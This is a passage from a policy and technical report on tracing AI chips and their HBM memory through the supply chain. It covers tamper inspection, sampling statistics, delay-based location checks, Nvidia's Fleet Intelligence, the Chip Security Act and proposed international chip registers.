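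A server maker would probably list each AI chip, or the board it sits on, as one part. This is reasonable, since nobody normally replaces the memory inside a chip. But the parts list for a server with eight Rubin chips would then have at most eight entries for them and no record of the 64 memory stacks inside.

A chipmaker could close this gap by having the processor read each stack's identification register at startup and sign the results with its own key. The memory maker could then match the serial numbers to its shipping records, which would link the wafer, stack, chip and server. A fake stack could still report a copied serial number, but if two chips reported the same number, investigators would know that at least one of the stacks was fake.

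### What companies do now

AMD runs a lookup service for some of its chips. A customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number and receives a signed hardware bill of materials, a record of a product's parts and their origins. The record includes the production lot, the factory and the die's position on the wafer. AMD lists export violations and overproduction among the problems that make such records necessary. The service starts with AMD's own silicon, and the company plans to add larger systems. AMD's description of the service doesn't mention HBM, which the company buys from others.

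The signature proves that AMD issued the record, but not that the customer has the chip it describes. If a counterfeiter printed a genuine chip's barcode on a fake, the service would return a valid record. The customer should therefore read the number from the chip itself, preferably along with a signed reply.

Large buyers want more than paperwork to show that hardware is genuine. At a NIST workshop in January 2026, Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone (NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, 2026). They had already announced Caliptra with AMD and Nvidia. Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that its other security checks rely on, intended for future processors, including graphics chips (Phoronix's *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust*). The Open Compute Project,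 an industry group that shares hardware designs, has published a method for checking the individual components in a server and warns cloud providers not to rely on purchase agreements alone.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends testing computers with TPMs and platform certificates before accepting them for national security work (SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management*).

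Agreement on a common tracking system is further off. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that participants in the workshop thought the problem was too large for any single company. But few wanted to replace their own tracking systems, and companies were reluctant to reveal data that gave them an advantage. Participants also didn't agree on who should pay. One group of cloud and chip companies aimed to settle on a minimum set of data within six months, then test it and assess its cost over the next six. NIST planned to start work on a prototype in mid-2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

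Lightman and colleagues add that advanced packaging makes the problem more urgent, because one chip can contain parts from several suppliers. HBM is an obvious example, but Samsung and SK Hynix, two of its three main makers, seem to have had little part in the discussion. The agenda in NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* lists a speaker from Micron, the third maker, but none from the other two.

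### Known tampering and disputed reports

A server can pass every identity check and still contain an extra part. The best evidence of tampering in transit is an internal NSA document from 2010, which journalists published in 2014 after Edward Snowden leaked it. It describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance devices and repacking the equipment for delivery.

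Adding a small component to hardware can also be cheap. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 worth of equipment to add a tiny chip to a Cisco firewall, a device that filters network traffic. The chip could take control of the firewall's settings.

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted spy chips on Supermicro server boards, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021. The claim remains unproven, although Elkins's work shows that such an attack is possible.

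Changes inside a chip would be harder to find. Daniel O'Loughlin of Qualcomm warns that a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, may pass standard tests and become active only under certain conditions. He considers the risk real and growing, though the industry association SEMI's summary of his talk (2026) doesn't describe a confirmed case.

### Why the connections between memory and processor matter

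An attacker who can reach the lines between memory and processor may be able to read or change the data they carry. In an ordinary server, these lines cross the circuit board to a removable memory module, so an attacker can fit an adapter between the module and its socket.

Researchers demonstrated two such attacks in 2025. Battering RAM used a $50 adapter on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail attacked the newer DDR5 with equipment that cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail also exposed keys that Intel processors use for attestation, so the researchers could forge replies that passed the check. A buyer can therefore trust a signed reply only to the extent that the key is protected.

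HBM is much harder to attack this way. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, all inside the package, and its contacts are a few dozen micrometres apart. At 8 gigabits per second, each bit lasts 125 trillionths of a second, so even a small added circuit would probably disturb the signal. Nvidia relies on this protection in the H100, which doesn't encrypt its HBM even in its secure computing mode.

JEDEC's standard lets a tester find breaks in these connections by setting a line's value at one end and reading it at the other. Manufacturers have good reason to run such electrical tests, because nobody can replace a faulty stack after packaging (Cadence).

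The standard also lets the processor route data around a broken line and record the repair permanently in the stack. A packaging plant could save that repair record with the serial number. If the chip's memory later showed different repairs, the stack might have come from another chip. New repairs can have an innocent cause, but a missing one would be very suspicious because the repairs are permanent.

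### What inspection can find, and how many servers to open

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing photographs with a known good board | Added, missing or replaced parts | Anything under a cooler or inside a package |
| X-ray | Hidden parts, empty packages and bad solder joints | Altered software and changes to tiny circuits |
| Electrical tests | Dead parts, wrong speed or capacity, and broken connections | Additions that stay inactive during the test |
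| Signed replies | Missing keys and altered built-in software | Added parts that don't affect the chip that signs |

A buyer needs a trustworthy example to compare the hardware against, and it usually has to come from the maker. At the NIST workshop, IBM described a nondestructive way to detect tampering during chip production. The method uses data collected on the production line, so it would help a chipmaker more than a buyer with a finished server.

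Software can check signed replies from every server in a delivery. Physical inspection takes skilled staff and may mean removing coolers, so most buyers could afford to inspect only a sample. If a share f of the servers has been altered and inspectors never miss an alteration, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n servers is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance in a very large delivery, the buyer would need to inspect this many:

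| Share of servers altered | Servers to inspect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Inspecting a sample of 299 servers at two hours each would take almost 600 hours. If inspectors noticed only half of the alterations, they would need a sample about twice as large.

Inspecting a random sample is likely to expose a warehouse full of dummies but unlikely to catch a single machine altered by a spy. If one server in a delivery of 1,000 has a hidden chip, inspecting 50 at random gives only a 5% chance of finding it. A buyer who fears a targeted attack could inspect every server meant for sensitive work, and could also assign servers to jobs at random after delivery so that an attacker wouldn't know which one to alter.

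### Tamper-evident enclosures for hot hardware

The simplest protection is a numbered seal over the screws of a server case, which the recipient can compare with a photograph. It costs little and doesn't affect cooling, but a skilled attacker may be able to copy or reattach it. Banks protect their most important cryptographic keys with stronger devices, some of which have a mesh of fine wires around the electronics and erase the keys if someone cuts it.

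Makers often fill such devices with resin, which wouldn't work around an AI chip. Suppose a chip gives off 1,000 watts through a surface of 25 square centimetres, and a millimetre of heat-conducting resin covers that surface:

temperature difference = heat × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

1,000 × 0.001 ÷ (1 × 0.0025) = 400 °C

A millimetre of copper, which conducts heat about 400 times better, would add only 1 °C, so the metal cooling plate would have to form one wall of the enclosure, with a mesh around the other sides. Enclosing a whole server is harder still, because a server with eight B200s gives off more than 14 kilowatts of heat, and every cooling pipe, air vent and cable needs an opening.

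Repairs also make seals harder to rely on. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 58.7% of them, or between four and five a day, to problems with the graphics processors. Not every fault requires someone to open a server, but frequent repairs would break many seals for innocent reasons. Staff would have to record each opening and reseal the case, and an attacker could pose as a repair technician.

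A mesh around only the chip that holds the server's keys would be more practical, because that chip produces little heat, but it wouldn't protect the rest of the board. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that AI hardware may need to withstand physical attacks by governments, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists tamper-resistant hardware as an unsolved problem. For an ordinary delivery, a sealed case and a signed parts check are a sensible minimum. A government that expects another government to tamper with its servers would also need to guard them from the factory onwards.

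## How a chip's location is checked after delivery

A signed reply shows that a genuine chip answered, but not where the chip is. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a fast reply must come from nearby.

GPS is poorly suited to checking a chip's location because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

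### From a reply time to a distance

The check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new challenge and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back.
3. The server notes the arrival time and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so:

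greatest distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond therefore allows 100 kilometres. Suppose a buyer has said that a chip will run in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply within 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would need at least:

2 × 2,600 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.026 seconds, or 26 milliseconds

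The chip can't have been in Shenzhen when it answered.

| Fastest reply to a server in Singapore | Greatest distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Singapore or the nearest parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | Also Kuala Lumpur, but not Jakarta or Bangkok |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | Also Jakarta and Bangkok, but no city in China |
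| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | Shenzhen becomes just possible |
| 50 milliseconds | 5,000 km | Also Beijing |

Timing a chip's replies is better at ruling out distant countries than at confirming an address. Even a one-millisecond reply can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or in a data centre in Johor, just across a narrow strait. If an export licence specifies a building, the exporter needs other evidence that the chip is inside it.

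Real replies take longer than the formula assumes because cables rarely follow a straight line, busy routers hold data, and the chip needs time to sign. If these delays add 10 milliseconds, the limit widens by 1,000 kilometres. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which removes much of the delay from congestion but not the delay from indirect cables or signing.

The check can confirm that a chip is near an approved place but can't prove that it is in a forbidden one, because distance and a bad connection both slow the reply. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore on a bad connection.

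### What several servers add

Each server's result gives a circle on the map, and the chip has to be inside every circle. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds and one in Bangkok within 11, it is within 500 kilometres of Singapore and 1,100 kilometres of Bangkok. The two cities are about 1,430 kilometres apart, so the circles overlap only in a strip of peninsular Malaysia and the sea on either side, which excludes Singapore itself.

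O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to combine the results. One calculates how far the chip could be from its claimed site in each direction, and the other searches for the location that best fits all the measurements. The first is safer for enforcement because a best fit can look precise even when the measurements allow a much larger area.

One nearby server usually narrows down a chip's location more than many distant ones, because the circle of possible locations around a server on another continent is so large that it rules out very little.

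### What the tests found

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements, from tests of whether rented machines were where the provider said they were.

| Rented machine | Servers or probes used | Tightest single limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine of ten false locations, but not Reykjavik |
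| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Placed within 270 km of the claimed site; ruled out all 11 false locations |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Placed within 44 km of the claimed site; ruled out all 11 false locations |

The Sofia machine timed its own connections to distant servers, and the best of them narrowed its location only to a large part of a continent. For the other two, the researchers used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices. One device happened to be close to the B200 and got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79-kilometre limit. The 44-kilometre figure is smaller than this guaranteed limit, so it is presumably the best estimate.

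The B200 test started with 169 devices. The researchers discarded one because it reported a reply time that was physically impossible for its registered location, which was probably wrong. Anyone running an official check would have to verify the locations of the landmarks as well as the chips.

These results show what the network allows, but the proposed check is harder than the test Alpay and Alpay ran, which timed an ordinary connection to the host computer with no signature from the chip. They identified the chip separately by measuring tiny differences in how long its parts take to reach memory. This fingerprint distinguished two chips with 100% accuracy, but they were different models, which are easier to tell apart than two B200s.

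The method has also been demonstrated with signed replies from H100s on servers rented from Google, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call that prototype rudimentary but think companies could start using the method within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's precision as relatively low and gives a longer estimate of two to four years. These assessments may differ partly because they consider different uses. A treaty between rival governments would need a check that a state can't defeat, while export enforcement benefits from anything that makes smuggling more expensive.

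### Silent chips, stored chips and loose memory

If a chip never responds to a location check, that alone doesn't show where it is. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, behind a firewall or still in its box. Some chips will stop responding simply because they have been replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and somebody would need to record what happened to each one.

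A chip's failure to respond to a location check is useful only if a rule attaches a consequence to it. For example, a rule could require the exporter to explain any chip that hasn't responded for a month, and an inspector could visit if the explanation was poor. In the Supermicro case, this would have raised an alarm before anyone visited the warehouse, because the thousands of dummy servers with copied labels couldn't have signed a challenge.

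Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. The owner would have to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to fetch it from another country without risk. This works even for chips that are switched off, and data centres already have routines for swapping out faulty ones. But embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise a replica.

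Timing can't track a chip while it is in a truck or a warehouse, since the chip needs power and a network connection to respond. Each test applies only to the moment it is run, so the server has to repeat it. The result is only as trustworthy as the chip's key, the connection and the landmark. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a capable opponent could evade the check. They would use it as a first alarm and follow up anything odd with video calls and site visits.

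These checks can't locate a loose HBM stack because it can't respond to a challenge. Once the packaging plant has joined the stack to a processor, a signed reply from the processor indirectly locates the memory too, provided nobody has replaced it. If someone later removes the stacks, the chip will probably stop responding, but the checks won't show where the stacks went.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A server in Singapore can respond promptly to the check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet, which is why the November 2026 remote-access rule requires information about customers as well as addresses.

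### What Fleet Intelligence reads

Nvidia already has software that could support location checks. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it as an optional update, first for Blackwell chips such as the B200, and was looking for ways to support older chips.

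The product is called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia (2026) made it generally available in May. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. They include:

- power use and temperature
- how busy the processors and memory are
- errors, including faults in the HBM and in the links between chips
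- versions of drivers and built-in software

The service also checks each chip's identity and built-in software, once a day or on request. The chip signs measurements, and another Nvidia service compares them with expected values. This works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but can't verify their identity, according to Nvidia's technical post. This gap is significant because many of the servers in the smuggling cases contained Hopper chips.

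It is less clear how the software establishes location. The technical post describes "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer enrolled at the same site, but no timing check. If the customer just types in a zone's address, the address has the same weakness as a signed end-user certificate. Nvidia may have added the timing check since then, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the company's later announcement doesn't describe the method.

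### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. In November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to new chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). At that point, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

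On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. The company gave no starting date and hasn't said what happens to a customer who refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

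The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, which is a small share of the total. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

660,000 smuggled ÷ 0.03 = 22 million

Even if all 100,000 were B200s, each with about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, they would make up only about 1% of that. The new requirement should raise the share, but it applies to neoclouds, and a front company that claims to be building a data centre for its own use might not count as one.

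Nvidia also said it would continue to check customer sites after delivery. The gap of 50,000 chips at Megaspeed shows that counting chips at a site isn't enough when nobody can say where the rest should be. Site visits and software would work better together. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first, then use a signed reply from a powered-on chip as confirmation.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

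Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would originally have required location verification on every advanced chip before export, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 3447*. Later versions give the Commerce Department a choice. The bill's House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered one detailed text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

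That text requires exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical procedure. The examples include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
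- timed replies to trusted landmark servers

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require timed replies from a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept an inventory from a large American one. It could also decide not to require location verification at all.

The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or any location check that needs physical changes to the chip. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and so are foundries that don't also design the chips.

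If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the June deadlines would fall as follows:

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| The final rule and the requirement for exported chips take effect | 1 year | End of 2027 |
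| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment | End of 2030 |

The reporting duty may matter more than the dates, because an exporter couldn't ignore a chip that had stopped responding. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a country of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. The June text provides only that the final rule "may include" such a duty.

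Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and harmed national security, and if its other powers couldn't solve the problem. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

By November 2026, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the Act in the final bill, Eastland reported in Business Standard. Her sources said the Act had changed very little in the negotiations. The final text was not yet public, so it was unclear whether the Act still included the reporting duty. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the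 president has to sign it.

### Backdoors and privacy

China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this, and said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). Beijing also describes the Chip Security Act and two related bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons.

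A timing check doesn't need a backdoor, because the chip only has to sign a number, not reveal its data or accept commands. Nvidia describes its agent as read-only and unable to change a chip's settings, and has published the code so that outsiders can check. This reasonably addresses concerns about the agent, but outsiders can't inspect the cloud service or the chip's built-in software in the same way. Reading the agent's code also won't convince a government that distrusts the United States that the chip has no backdoor.

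Privacy is a stronger objection to Fleet Intelligence than to timing checks. Timing checks reveal roughly where a chip is. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy the chips are and when they fail. A cloud company may regard that data as trade secrets and may not want to send it to a supplier in another country. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by asking only for the signed replies and their times. The June text directs Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries that restrict data transfers, but doesn't specify a solution.

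Nvidia earlier worried that foreign buyers would lose trust in American chips and turn to Huawei. Transformer reports that Huawei's chips are still far behind in quality and scale, which limits how many customers would switch. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software also weakens that objection, though the decision came just before its chief executive had to answer questions in Congress.

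### Cost and feasibility

In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it passed any law. They called the tracking requirements burdensome and doubted that the requirements would work.

The known costs are modest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that a landmark network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year:

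100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million per year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million per year

That comes to between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip per year for a million exported chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. The estimate doesn't include the staff who would have to investigate chips that don't respond, and they could easily cost more than the servers.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would require about ten more government employees and cost the government $12 million through 2031. It puts the cost to companies that don't need export licences below $214 million a year. That figure excludes the exporters most affected, because federal law doesn't treat a new condition on an export licence as a mandate.

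The groups' objection to the timing was stronger. The 2025 bill gave Commerce only 180 days, while a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, says the chips already contain a suitable key, so a software update may be enough. The longer deadline removes much of the remaining concern, and the June text doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks.

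### Are periodic inspections enough?

Other critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act lists "periodic" audits but does not require any to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move or stage hardware beforehand. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the deadlines have doubled since 2025 and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

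The criticism about surprise is sound, and the Supermicro warehouse is an example of what an announced visit can miss. But "periodic" doesn't rule out short notice, so Commerce could require unannounced visits in its final rule. It could also combine them with timed replies at random hours, which cost almost nothing to repeat. The deadlines are maximums, and Commerce could act sooner if it had the staff. Rehman also objects that the Act allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. If Commerce did keep one, a later administration could drop it.

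## Registries, inspections and memory counts in proposed agreements

The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported AI chips. Several researchers have proposed a far larger international register of advanced AI chips, checked by inspectors. Most of them worry that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and they want governments to be able to limit the training of the most powerful models. A government can't tell whether a rival is obeying such a limit unless it knows who has the chips. No government has adopted any of these plans.

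### From the plant to a named owner

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described an early version. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It would work like this:

1. A group of governments monitors the plants that make advanced chips and counts their output. In 2023 there were fewer than two dozen such plants.
2. The plants send wafers and dies to packaging companies under secure transport. If any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible.
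3. When a chip reaches its final owner, the group enters the chip's unique number in a directory under that owner's name.
4. The directory stays up to date when owners resell chips or damage them.
5. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory and ask the owners to produce them.

The inspectors would check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read a log of the chip's activity. At random moments, the chip would copy the part of an AI model held in its HBM and save a short digital fingerprint of the copy to the log. The owner would then have to show which training run the fingerprint came from. Owners who didn't want inspectors in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site.

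Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes in more detail how inspectors could check such a register. States would declare their chips and the machines that make them. They could keep data-centre chips only at production, storage, computing and destruction sites, or in transit for a limited time. Instruments on the chip-making machines would measure output, and monitors at the plant exits would look for undeclared shipments. Baker offers this scheme as evidence that verification is feasible, not as a policy recommendation.

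Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a chip register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would cover each chip from fabrication to destruction. Auditors would later make random checks along the route from chip plants to data centres. None of the six companies makes HBM, so the record of a memory stack would begin only when it reached TSMC, unless the memory makers reported too.

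*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking equipment and materials before they are used to make chips. Its list includes lithography machines, photomasks, process gases, and the equipment for hybrid bonding and for making HBM, but not HBM stacks. Suppliers would have to declare what they sell, and inspectors could compare barcodes or radio tags with the transfer records. Other registers would cover what chip plants produce and who owns each finished chip.

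The register in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) relies on a proposed security processor, which would share a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip and check what the chip runs. The processor could also log every period without power. The owner would have to explain those periods at the next inspection, because someone might have switched the chip off to tamper with it.

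The strictest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Under the agreement, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

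| Proposal | What it records | Who holds the record | Who inspects | What follows a missing item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Wafers and dies in transit, then each chip's owner | A group of governments | Governments or an international body | The last holder is responsible; large losses lead to an investigation |
| Baker | Location and number of each chip and chipmaking machine | An international organisation | International inspectors | An investigation of the site, its owner and the host state |
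| Belfield | Transfers and owners of advanced chips | The participating governments | Auditors | The last holder is responsible |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Equipment, materials, chip output, sales and owners | An international body | That body, national regulators and approved auditors | Seizure, loss of supplies, export controls or sanctions |
| Aarne and Petrie | Chips, data centres, chip plants and chipmaking machines | An international body | Inspectors making random site visits | Retaliation by other states, or remote shutdown of the chip |
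| Scher and colleagues | Existing and new AI chips | The coalition | Coalition inspectors with continuous access at first | International pressure, including sanctions |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including two from the table, and finds a register of chip locations in seven. It finds none in the eighth, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, although that proposal's text also describes a record of where each chip is used.

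### Making the last holder responsible

Shavit applies last-holder responsibility to wafers and dies, and Belfield applies it to finished chips. The rule would give every company on the route a reason to check the goods before signing for them and to get a signature before handing them over.

The companies that handle loose HBM between the memory maker and the packaging plant now accept sealed boxes, so making them answer for missing stacks would be a real change. A forwarder couldn't open the moisture-proof bags to count the stacks, so it would probably insist on better seals and precise weights, or charge more for the risk.

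The rule is much weaker when the last holder has little to lose. Smugglers have used front companies in several of the server cases, and a front company can close as soon as investigators call. A register could reduce this problem by accepting only companies that have passed an ownership check or paid a deposit.

Penalties also depend on national governments. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that their international body may have no formal power over states, so customs agencies would have to seize undeclared chips and regulators would have to cut off offenders. Aarne and Petrie suggest a more direct penalty, in which a chip would stop working if it wasn't at its registered location. Chipmakers would probably resist this, since Nvidia has already argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch.

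### How many chips to check

The formula for finding altered servers in a delivery also works for missing chips. If a share f of the chips on a register are missing and inspectors ask to see n of them at random, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The size of the register hardly matters, which makes random checks cheap when many chips are missing. The world had about 20.2 million leading AI chips by the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use. For a register of 20 million:

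| Chips missing | Share of the register | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 |
| 16 | 0.00008% | 3.4 million |

Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, three inspectors could probably detect the loss of 20,000 chips within a year, but detecting the loss of 16 would take 3,400 inspectors. Random checks therefore can't enforce the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, who would also rely on intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers.

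Shavit's own estimate is 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. His inspectors have a harder task than finding missing chips, because they are looking for traces of a forbidden training run. He assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ operations that lasted a month would need about 1,300 of them:

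10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁵ per second × 2.6 million seconds) ≈ 1,300 chips

Those chips make up 0.013% of the total, and each has about a 95% chance of having saved a fingerprint during the month. For a 90% chance of finding one, inspectors need about 19,000 checks a month, or 232,000 a year. With 20 million chips, they would need about twice as many checks.

These calculations depend partly on the register being complete, because inspectors can't select a chip that nobody entered. Chips that a smuggler bought before registration would never appear in the sample, however large it was.

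Inspectors also have to choose sites at random. If they visit only the sites that are easy to reach, an owner can keep those in order and take chips from the others.

Finally, the owner must have no time to move chips. If a secret site is four hours away and inspectors give a day's notice, the owner can bring back whichever chips the inspectors request. Baker therefore recommends short notice, guards at the exits during an inspection, and a minimum time that each chip must stay at a site. Without that minimum, an owner could claim to have shipped the requested chip the day before. Sending chips to a neutral site protects the owner's secrets but gives a dishonest owner more time to move chips.

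A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. If owners forgot to report replacements for 0.5% of their chips, 3,000 checks would turn up about 15 discrepancies even with no theft. Inspectors would need to investigate them all, or look for a site with far more discrepancies than the others.

Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices at the factory. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one of them. Testing three in every 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%.

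### Memory as a second count

A chip register depends on honest reports from chip plants and packagers. Memory counts offer a way to check those reports, because other companies make the memory. Someone who secretly packaged 10,000 chips with eight memory stacks each would have to explain where the 80,000 stacks came from.

Some of the proposals already point this way. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests monitoring HBM production, processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*). It doesn't explain how to compare the totals, and neither do the other proposals described here. The balance below is an illustration of how that could work, with invented figures:

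stacks made = stacks in finished chips + stacks added to stock + scrap + recorded losses

Suppose the memory makers report 10 million stacks in a year. The packaging plants report 1.1 million finished chips with eight stacks each, 700,000 stacks added to stock, and 400,000 scrapped or lost:

1,100,000 × 8 = 8,800,000 stacks in finished chips

8,800,000 + 700,000 + 400,000 = 9,900,000 stacks accounted for

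10,000,000 − 9,900,000 = 100,000 stacks missing

100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 chips

The gap is 1%, the same margin that the US licence exception for slower memory allows. Yet 12,500 chips, even if no faster than H100s, would have nearly 800 times the computing power that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored site. TrendForce's forecast implies roughly 104 million stacks a year, and a 1% error in counting them would leave enough memory for 130,000 chips unaccounted for.

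A difference in closing dates alone could cause an error of this size. A company that makes 10 million stacks a year makes about 192,000 a week, so if it closed its books a week later than its customer did, the two totals could differ by almost twice the missing amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) deals with the same timing problem in its estimates of how much memory, processor silicon and packaging the leading chip designers use. A chip sold in one quarter may contain memory from the quarter before, so Epoch AI counts the parts in the quarter when the plant probably used them. It also adjusts for unsold stock and for chips stranded by export controls.

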